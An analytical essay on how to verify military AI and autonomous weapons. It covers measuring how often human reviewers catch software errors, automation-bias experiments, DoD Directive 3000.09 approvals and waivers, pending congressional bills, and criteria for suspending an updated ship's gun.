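Developers cannot collect enough evidence to support some claims. The US Federal Aviation Administration once specified that a new air traffic control system should be down for no more than three seconds a year. According to Jackson, it would have taken ten years just to gather the data to support that claim. The agency later relaxed the limit to five minutes, and eventually cancelled the system after spending several billion dollars.

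Other arguments rest on how developers built the software rather than on what it does. Jackson criticises regulators who approve complex software because its developers followed a set process and did some testing. In 2001 a radiation therapy machine that American regulators had approved gave fatal overdoses to patients in Panama because its software was badly engineered.

A long service record can also make people stop looking for dangers. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years. They missed the fire hazard that probably caused the loss. A navy could make the same mistake with a gun that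 has worked for decades.

An independent reviewer can look for these failures by looking for ways each supporting claim could be false and asking whether anyone would notice. At Dhahran, the claim would have been that no crew would run Patriot long enough for it to lose a target. The Army could have checked this by asking its batteries how long they had been running the system.

The National Research Council says that if a system is dependable only when people act in certain ways, the evidence must include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. If the gun's safety case relies on a crew member to veto a bad shot within six seconds, it needs a measurement of how often crew members do this, just as it needs measured rates for the recogniser and the monitor.

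## Testing whether the human reviewer catches errors

Testers can measure how often a reviewer stops bad shots by presenting recommendations they already know to be right or wrong. The share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer refuses is the catch rate, c in the earlier formula e × (1 − c).

### Errors caught and good targets refused

Suppose a targeting aid makes 100 recommendations and 5 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones stops 4 and lets 1 through. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent stops 2 and lets 3 through.

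A reviewer can also raise the catch rate by refusing more recommendations, whether or not they are correct. The table therefore adds invented figures for the 95 correct recommendations. It also adds a third reviewer, who refuses 80 per cent of recommendations at random without looking at them.

| Reviewer | Wrong, stopped | Wrong, approved | Correct, refused | Correct, approved | Wrong share of approvals |
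|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 1 | 19 | 76 | 1.3% |
| Hurried | 2 | 3 | 0 | 95 | 3.1% |
| Random | 4 | 1 | 76 | 19 | 5% |

The random reviewer has the same catch rate as the careful one, but 5 per cent of the strikes it approves are still wrong, the same share as with no review. Testers therefore also need to measure how often a reviewer refuses correct recommendations.

The careful reviewer prevents two more wrong engagements than the hurried one but refuses 19 more real targets. The careful reviewer is therefore better only if a wrong engagement does more than 9.5 times as much harm as refusing a real target. That is easy to accept for a targeting aid if most refused targets will still be there tomorrow, but harder for a ship's gun, because a refused target may be a missile that hits the ship.

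The number of recommendations matters as much as the share of errors that reviewers catch. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, gives the example that people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, the human process leads to one wrong strike a year and the AI process to one every two days. To reduce the AI process to one wrong strike a year, reviewers would have to catch about 99.9 per cent of the errors.

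### How many planted errors a test needs

The earlier calculation for error-free trials also works for a reviewer, with each planted error as one trial. To claim a catch rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, testers need a number of errors, n, for which

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

With 58 planted errors the left side is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.048. The reviewer must therefore catch all 59 planted errors. A test that allows one miss needs 93 planted errors.

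This test is hard to pass. A reviewer whose true catch rate is exactly 95 per cent would catch all 59 errors only about one time in 20, and a reviewer would need a true rate of almost 99 per cent to have an even chance of passing.

If 59 officers review one planted error each, the result shows only their average catch rate. A rate of 95 per cent could mean that every officer misses one error in 20, or that one officer in 20 approves everything and the others catch every error. To tell these apart, testers need to give each officer many planted errors.

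The planted errors should also be ones the software makes in practice. A reviewer can easily catch a hospital labelled as a tank, but a civilian lorry that looks like a rocket launcher in snow may fool the reviewer as well as the software.

Reviewers who see an error every few minutes will probably look harder than they would on duty. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people missed more errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. But a test with errors as rare as they are on duty can take too long to run. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a test with 59 errors needs 1,180 recommendations, or about 197 hours of work at ten minutes each. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it needs 59,000 recommendations. Most tests will therefore have to use more frequent errors, and their results will overstate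 how well reviewers catch errors on duty.

### What a useful check requires

In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, according to Military Times. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the software. A reviewer also needs practice with wrong recommendations. Testers can vary each of these conditions and measure how it affects the share of errors the reviewer catches.

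Time is the simplest condition to vary. A navy could measure what share of errors its gun crews catch when they have 48 seconds and when they have 6, using the same mix of tracks. Testers can also tighten the limit partway through a session. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues did this towards the end of a simulated missile-planning task in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, to test whether people rely more on software when hurried.

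The reviewer's information has to be independent of the machine's. An officer who checks a misaligned radar by looking at the same radar will see the same false bearing. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem in targeting, where software may narrow the options before a commander knows there was a choice. The commander then can't consider the options that were left out. To measure how much independent information helps, testers could give one group of reviewers only the software's summary and another group the original images as well, then compare the share of errors each group catches.

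Even when the rules allow an officer to refuse, having to justify each refusal to a superior, but not each approval, gives the officer a reason to approve. In an exercise, a senior officer could press for quick approvals while testers count how many planted errors get through. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress in a military hierarchy.

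The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when doing so took a little extra work. If approving a target takes one click and refusing it means filling in a form, the form may reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch.

Training should include errors that the crew cannot anticipate. Another witness at the September hearing, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa, called for specialised training for people who work with targeting systems. The final test must use different errors from those in training, or it will measure how well the crew remembers them.

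### Experiments on automation bias

Around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, an operator might have up to 128 missiles in the air and would have to choose quickly which one to redirect. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend a missile.

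Sixty-four engineering students at the University of Virginia received about an hour and a half of training and then a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student made one choice with the software's ranking on the page and one without it. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the software could not take into account and that made its top recommendation wrong.

Students chose faster with the ranking, but it did not significantly change their overall accuracy. They gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). The test involved only two decisions on paper, so it is weak evidence about how a missile operator would perform. Even so, Cummings and Guerlain changed the design so that the next prototype would list every missile that could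 reach the target without recommending one.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice that was attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random.

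People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people who know just enough about AI to be overconfident in it.

A catch rate can't be calculated from their figures, which include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they got 2.65 right on average, when guessing would give 2.5.

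Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice answers right, and the comparison group got 52 per cent. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

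These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. This implies that cadets caught about 92 per cent of the errors and the public about 82 per cent.

Both are probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, which is almost exactly the number expected if 236 people each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose first answer matched the AI's wrong advice had no reason to change it, and so would appear to have resisted the advice. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in about 44 per cent of trials.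 This probably overstates their distrust, since some of them had already given the right answer.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. Changing answers more often for a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. But when a military introduces a new system, crews may check the software less if its developer has exaggerated how well it was tested.

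The largest experimental study of soldiers suggests the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

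Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limits. It compares soldiers' approval of recommendations from two sources, so it does not show how often they catch a wrong one. More detail made people more willing to accept the software's advice, which is an improvement only if the extra approvals go mostly to correct recommendations. To find out, a tester would have to plant errors among the recommendations.

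The recent literature on nuclear warning contains more argument than measurement. Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. But he expects the danger to depend mainly on whether a state is confident its weapons would survive a first strike, because a state that isn't is more likely to automate in risky ways.

### How far students stand in for trained crews

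Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a simple task that fairly junior personnel carry out. The West Point results weaken that defence, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as young members of the public. Training may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two surveys were three years apart, the cadets were mostly men, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

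Other fields show a similar gap. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks like their own. Several of the nine that did recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks they knew nothing about. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in studies where experts showed it on realistic tasks.

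Training doesn't remove the problem, though. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for boredom or habit to set in, so an officer ten hours into a shift, whose software has been right 400 times in a row, may do worse than a cadet earning course credit.

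A verifier can use these experiments to decide what to vary in a test, but has to measure the catch rate by testing the people who will do the job, on the equipment they will use.

### Review times in AI-assisted targeting

Most of what the public knows about review times in war comes from allegations. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) discusses April 2024 reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which a reader quotes on Schneier on Security, repeats claims that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

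According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the Israeli military's position is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. This doesn't answer the allegation, because a commander can also approve a target in 20 seconds. Citing a later Washington Post report, Kahn and colleagues write that the claim about operators having only seconds was likely wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. None of these accounts includes logged review times, which would settle the factual dispute.

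If the figures were right, the short reviews would have been a staffing choice. Checking 37,000 targets for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, which 100 reviewers could finish in a little over ten 12-hour days. Unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, a headquarters can often make more time for each review by assigning more people or approving fewer targets.

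Militaries use the software partly to reduce staffing. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System with 20 people, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. They also cite reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Those figures measure the speed of the whole process, not how long anyone spent checking a target.

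Official investigations have so far added little evidence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab in southern Iran and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Military investigators said American forces had probably fired it. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped select the school, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by the September hearing, Military Times reports. It is therefore still unknown whether AI was involved or what any reviewer saw.

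The school is an example of a target that a reviewer could have checked against independent information. It once stood inside a Revolutionary Guards compound but was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 it had its own website and was active on social media. A reviewer with only an old map of the compound might have approved the target even after studying it for an hour. Searching for the building's current use could have turned up the school in minutes.

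Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked at the hearing how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. In May, a review by the Pentagon's inspector general had found problems with the department's programme for reducing civilian harm, including that it had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended. Without records of strike accuracy and civilian harm, nobody can compare the share of errors that reviewers catch in a test with what happened in the field.

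### When the machine might do better alone

People also make mistakes under stress, as the Vincennes crew did, and a tested machine might make fewer. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and misses in nuclear early warning because it can process large amounts of data quickly. It also presents the opposing argument, for which Petrov's decision in 1983 is the usual example.

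The commission opened its September hearing with another example of human judgement. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's eyes and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. We can't estimate how often people catch errors from stories like this, or how often they make them from cases like the Vincennes.

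The measured rates allow a more direct comparison. Let r be the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer refuses. Adding the reviewer reduces the expected loss when

e × c × F > (1 − e) × r × M.

The careful reviewer in the example has a c of 0.8 and an r of 0.2. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, this reviewer is worth having when F is more than 4.75 times M. If better software makes only one wrong recommendation in 1,000, a reviewer with the same c and r is worth having only when F is more than about 250 times M, because nearly all of the reviewer's refusals are then of good targets.

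So the argument for removing the reviewer gets stronger as the software improves, provided that its measured error rate still applies. If a new landscape or an enemy decoy pushes the error rate e back up to 5 per cent, the reviewer is useful again. A reviewer is valuable partly because the estimate of e may be wrong, but offers little protection against that if they rely on the same information as the software or have stopped paying attention.

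To find out whether reviewers catch a given system's errors, testers would need to compare three arrangements on the same recorded cases: the software alone, trained crews with only the sensor data, and crews with the software. The cases should have known answers and occur in the proportions expected in service. Testers should also include a separate set of unusual cases. Crews should work under the time limits they would face in service, and no crew should see the same case twice. The government should set F and M before anyone sees the results.

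Only the decisions that the reviewer changes affect a comparison between the software alone and the software plus a reviewer. The careful reviewer changes 23 decisions in 100, 4 for the better and 19 for the worse. Testers can therefore concentrate on establishing the right answer in those 23 cases.

They should also repeat the comparison with different shares of wrong advice, because the result can depend on how often the aid is wrong. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which pilots with a decision aid did better than those without it when its advice was right and worse when it was wrong.

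The results may well differ between systems. A crew with six seconds to decide may catch so few errors that the software alone does as well, while analysts with an hour and their own sources may catch most of them. For nuclear early warning, testers can't complete the comparison because they have no recording of a real attack. They can still replay past false alarms to officers and to the software and count how many each rejects, though an officer who has studied the history will recognise known cases, such as the alarm set off when the radar at Thule detected the moon.

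## Who approves the system and who keeps checking it

Someone has to decide whether the test evidence is good enough to put a weapon into service. For some autonomous weapons, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to agree before the department commits to building the weapon, and three to agree again before anyone uses it in operations.

### The two reviews

The first review comes before formal development, once engineers have a preliminary design. The second comes before fielding, which includes any operational use, even of a prototype.

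| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that they can, with the actual displays and training |
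| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Results of those tests, including possible enemy countermeasures |
| Failures | The design limits their probability and consequences | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and engineers have shown they can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

At the first review, the officials also check that the weapon will finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.

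The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, doesn't sign the approval at either point. The office sets standards for realistic trials, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and has a seat on the group that advises the officials who do sign. Those officials could therefore approve a weapon despite the office's doubts.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for testing to "a sufficient standard", given the harm a wrong engagement could do, and has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee how minimum thresholds are set. After 3,000 trials with airliners and no errors, one official might accept an upper bound of one error in 1,000, while another might want three million trials. The signatories could settle this by writing a maximum error rate into the first approval, before anyone has test results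 to defend.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four groups from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects;
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

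The second group probably includes a Patriot battery guarding an occupied base, as well as the ship's gun. A system like the one that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 could therefore enter service today without the senior review. Crews need these weapons when missiles are incoming, and navies have used them for decades. That experience supports a shorter review more than no review, because the Patriot crews of 2003 were also using an established system.

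Exempt weapons still need verification, realistic testing and a legal review. The department's acquisition rules should also require a written record of why each weapon is exempt. A commander needs specific approval before using an exempt weapon for something outside the exemption, such as firing automatically at people on shore.

The directive leaves out targeting aids and nuclear warning software, but Congress has partly covered them through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The act for fiscal year 2026 gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A major system has at least 500 users a year in the department, so an AI system used only by 200 trained officers at a warning centre would not qualify, however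 much harm its errors could do.

### Who can waive the review

Any of the four officials who sign the approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate rules on testing, so it gives officials no grounds to skip tests.

Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver, so Congress may not hear about a weapon until it has been in use for a month. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must give the reason, the system and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon also need not send a second notice if the waiver runs longer than expected, and they propose requiring one.

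Congress also gets an annual report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Neither the notice nor the report gives Congress a vote on the weapon.

### A British comparison

Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this leaves the amount of involvement to be decided for each weapon. Press reports in 2026 suggested that Britain might relax its position on human target selection. If it did, British testers would have to show that the software alone could meet the error rate they now expect of the software and a person together.

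After the inquiry into the Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate air safety separately from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. It checks whether an aircraft is safe to fly rather than whether a weapon picks the right target. But a weapons regulator could work on the same principle, with its own power to withhold approval, which the American testing office lacks under Directive 3000.09.

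### Weak points in the evidence

The directive makes each military service responsible for both designing and testing its weapons. The independent testing office approves operational trial plans only for major programmes and others designated for its oversight. On a smaller programme, most of the evidence the signatories see may come from the developer and the service that wants the weapon.

Test results can mislead a reviewer even if none are falsified, because the developer may show only the best ones. Software that makes an average of one error per 1,000 trials has a 37 per cent chance of completing a 1,000-trial test without an error. If a developer runs four such tests, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one will be error-free, and a reviewer who sees only that one will overestimate the software's reliability. The reviewer therefore needs a list of every planned test, made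 before testing starts, and the results of all of them.

Secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to notice the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Even unclassified documents can be hard to get. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of Bloomberg's report on the April 2026 targeting doctrine, notes that the latest edition available to the public is the outdated one from 2018.

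Keeping some results secret makes sense, because an enemy who knew which decoys had fooled a weapon would use them. That isn't a reason to exclude a second team of testers with security clearances, or to keep the method and the pass mark secret too.

Short schedules also limit how much live testing can show. A 90-day programme with one live firing a week gets about 13 firings. Even if all 13 succeed, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 21 per cent. Simulation can add many more trials, but live firings are needed to check the simulator.

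Pressure to move faster is growing. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for weapons that destroy drones. Slow approval can lead to deaths if a base has no defence against drones in the meantime. *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, in Defense Daily, reports that the department plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command by next October.

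The independent testing office has shrunk since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46, about half the previous number, after a review that he said had found redundant work. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Cutting any work that duplicates the services' own tests would save money, but reviewers also use a second test, run by people who don't need the weapon to pass, to find out whether the first was sound.

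### What the January 2026 memorandum changed

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

The evidence suggests that the requirement still applied in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service described it as US policy in late March, and AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from June, calls the 2023 directive the current one. President Trump's order that month to update the directive also implies that it was still in force. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

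The memorandum did change the priorities of the people who apply the directive. Basumallik and colleagues quote the lines "speed wins" and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The second means that fielding a system too late is worse than fielding one that doesn't quite do what its users intend. That may be right for a base under daily drone attack and wrong for a targeting aid near a city, so weighing the two risks separately for each weapon would be better than making a single ruling for the whole department.

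The memorandum also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might be able to waive its testing rules, although the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review. A verifier should therefore ask for a list of every waiver granted for the system, whoever granted it.

### Anthropic and the right to judge reliability

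The AI company Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans. AP reports that Hegseth insisted the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. On 27 February he directed officials to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. Human Rights Watch notes that the Pentagon soon signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

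Anthropic's case on weapons was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed for defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon insisted that a supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful military operation.

Whether a use is lawful and whether a model is reliable enough are related but separate judgements. A lawyer can find that a type of weapon is lawful in principle before anyone knows whether its software makes an error once in a hundred trials or once in a million. So even under an agreement that allows any lawful use, someone must still measure the error rate.

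The supplier knows how it trained the model and where the model failed in the supplier's tests. It may know little about the rest of the weapon, such as an interlock or a geographic limit that would make some of the model's errors harmless. The military knows the weapon and the intended operating conditions, and is accountable for what happens. Both have interests that could affect their judgment of the system. The military wants the weapon soon, and the supplier may want to protect its reputation as well as the people near the target.

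A better arrangement would treat the supplier's warning like any other stated limit on a component. If a radar's maker said it was unreliable in heavy rain, the navy could still use it in rain, but would first need its own evidence that this was safe. For a weapon that uses a model, an independent tester with access to both could judge the evidence. A contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons is cruder because it can stop an untested use but doesn't cover a targeting aid whose reviewer approves each recommendation in 20 seconds.

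The presidential memorandum of June 2026 favoured the Pentagon. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), it calls for contract clauses that prevent companies from blocking the use of an AI system or disabling, degrading or materially modifying it. This helps verification, because a supplier's changes to the model could make earlier test results obsolete. But it also means that a supplier that finds a dangerous fault can't switch the model off, so the military needs a quick way to receive the supplier's warning and suspend the system itself.

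### The Senate committee's rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a set of rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The draft would turn the directive's review into law and specify criteria for testing. As the Arms Control Association describes it, a system would also have to:

- let operators supervise it and stop an engagement;
- have a fail-safe way to return to manual control;
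- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The requirement to keep records would help most after an accident. American commanders declined to attach data recorders to their Patriot batteries before the miss at Dhahran. Accounts of review times in Gaza still conflict because nobody has published the logs.

The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are more common than wrong engagements. Suppose a fleet of guns has one wrong engagement every 25 years and ten near misses a year, and a software update doubles both rates. The fleet would still have a 92 per cent chance of no wrong engagement in the next year, but it could expect about 20 near misses. At the old rate, it would have 20 or more in fewer than one year in 200, so the repository could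 reveal the problem before anyone died. The comparison is fair only if the guns run for as many hours as before, in similar traffic, and crews report as readily. Crews who are punished for reporting will soon report fewer near misses, which will make the system look safer than it is.

The committee took much of its language from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require routine testing throughout a system's life. A separate and more specific bill from Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would make the testing office certify a system before fielding and require new tests after any significant software update or change of environment. The office would also have to publish its standards, including one for how well people and machines perform together, in unclassified form where practicable.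 These duties would be hard to carry out with half the staff and a third of the budget.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a House bill would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for the first five years. This would address the common-cause problem that arises when a reviewer sees only the software's version of the evidence. The bill exempts missile defence, where there is seldom time for such a check.

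None of the 2027 proposals had become law by early December 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, but that a July vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed, and that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Staff from the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that they were still negotiating in November.

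The House text is looser on autonomous weapons than the Senate's. Basumallik and colleagues report that it gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't finish work on them by 3 January 2027. Reed, who helped write the Senate language, is in line to chair the committee after that, so the language would probably return.

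### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would also prohibit applying lethal force without appropriate human judgement.

Existing law is weaker. The NDAA for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, but that policy doesn't specify what testers should measure. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon likewise promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions.

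The proposed ban would be easy to understand and worth having, but it would leave most of the false alarm problem unsolved. In 1979 and 1980, the danger was that people would believe false warnings from computers, which had no authority to launch anything themselves. Under the ban, a learned component could still merge the satellite and radar data, estimate the size of an attack and present the result to a president with a few minutes to decide. The ban also would not cover AI that selects nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit in a separate bill.

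The 2022 promise is broader because it also covers the actions that inform the president. To verify it, an inspector would have to trace the warning back to the sensors and confirm that each critical step has a person with independent evidence and enough time to use it.

### A software update, part by part

Suppose a navy wants its ship's gun to fire automatically at attack drones flying at 50 metres a second. The ship's monitor currently blocks automatic fire at anything slower than 280 metres a second. Engineers retrain the recogniser on recordings of drones and change the monitor to allow automatic fire at slower objects if they are below 100 metres and not transmitting a civil identification code.

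An airliner passing 300 metres up is still safe from automatic fire. But a friendly helicopter with a broken transmitter now meets the exception when it comes in to land on the ship. The old tests don't show how often the gun would fire at it, because the monitor used to block every such shot.

| Part | What changed | Evidence that lapses | What to run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Nothing | None, if the installed code is identical | An automatic comparison with the proven version |
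| Recogniser | Possibly every number inside it | All its measured error rates, including those for airliners | Airliner tracks, plus drones, helicopters and birds |
| Monitor | The new exception | The proof that it blocks all slow objects | A new proof, and trials with false height readings |
| Radar and gun | Nothing | None for missiles, but there is none yet for drones | Live firings at target drones |
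| Crew | The gun now fires at slow objects unless they intervene | The catch rate for those objects | Planted errors, including friendly helicopters |

Retraining the recogniser to identify drones can change its answer for any object, so the engineers can't test the update on drones alone. Replaying 3,000 recorded airliner tracks at a tenth of a second each takes five minutes, so they have little reason to leave them out. However, if the engineers used those recordings to choose between versions of the update, a run without errors no longer supports the usual bound on the error rate. The testing office should therefore keep a separate set of recordings that the developers never see.

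The directive's rules on updates are based on the system's operating states, such as standby, tracking and firing. Testers must identify any new states, and the testing office can order extra tests of each one. It can also order a new operational test of the whole system if the update changes how the system moves between states. This update makes such a change, because the gun can now go from tracking a slow object to firing at it without the crew's approval.

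A weapon that has been through the senior review needs another if its algorithms, targets or operating environment have changed "substantially". The gun is exempt as long as it still defends a crewed ship against objects, so the navy can approve updates itself. Small updates to a reviewed weapon might never trigger a new review, even if they add up to a large change. If each of 20 updates changes the software's output on a different 2 per cent of tracks, the final version differs from the reviewed one on 40 per cent of them. Reviewers should therefore compare each update with the version they approved as well as the one before it.

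Testing an update thoroughly can also take too long. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software arrived a day after the Scud struck. When a fault is known, the quickest remedy is usually a restriction that needs little testing, such as an order to restart the system every eight hours. Engineers can then test the permanent correction properly while crews follow the order.

### When to suspend use

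The navy should decide what will suspend automatic mode before the update reaches a ship, because afterwards there will always be some reason to carry on. For this gun, the list might be:

- a wrong engagement, or a near miss that nobody can explain;
- installed software that differs from the approved version;
- a known friendly aircraft that appears as unknown at the start of a watch;
- traffic or weather outside the approved operating conditions;
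- 20 near misses across the fleet within a year, when the expected number is ten.

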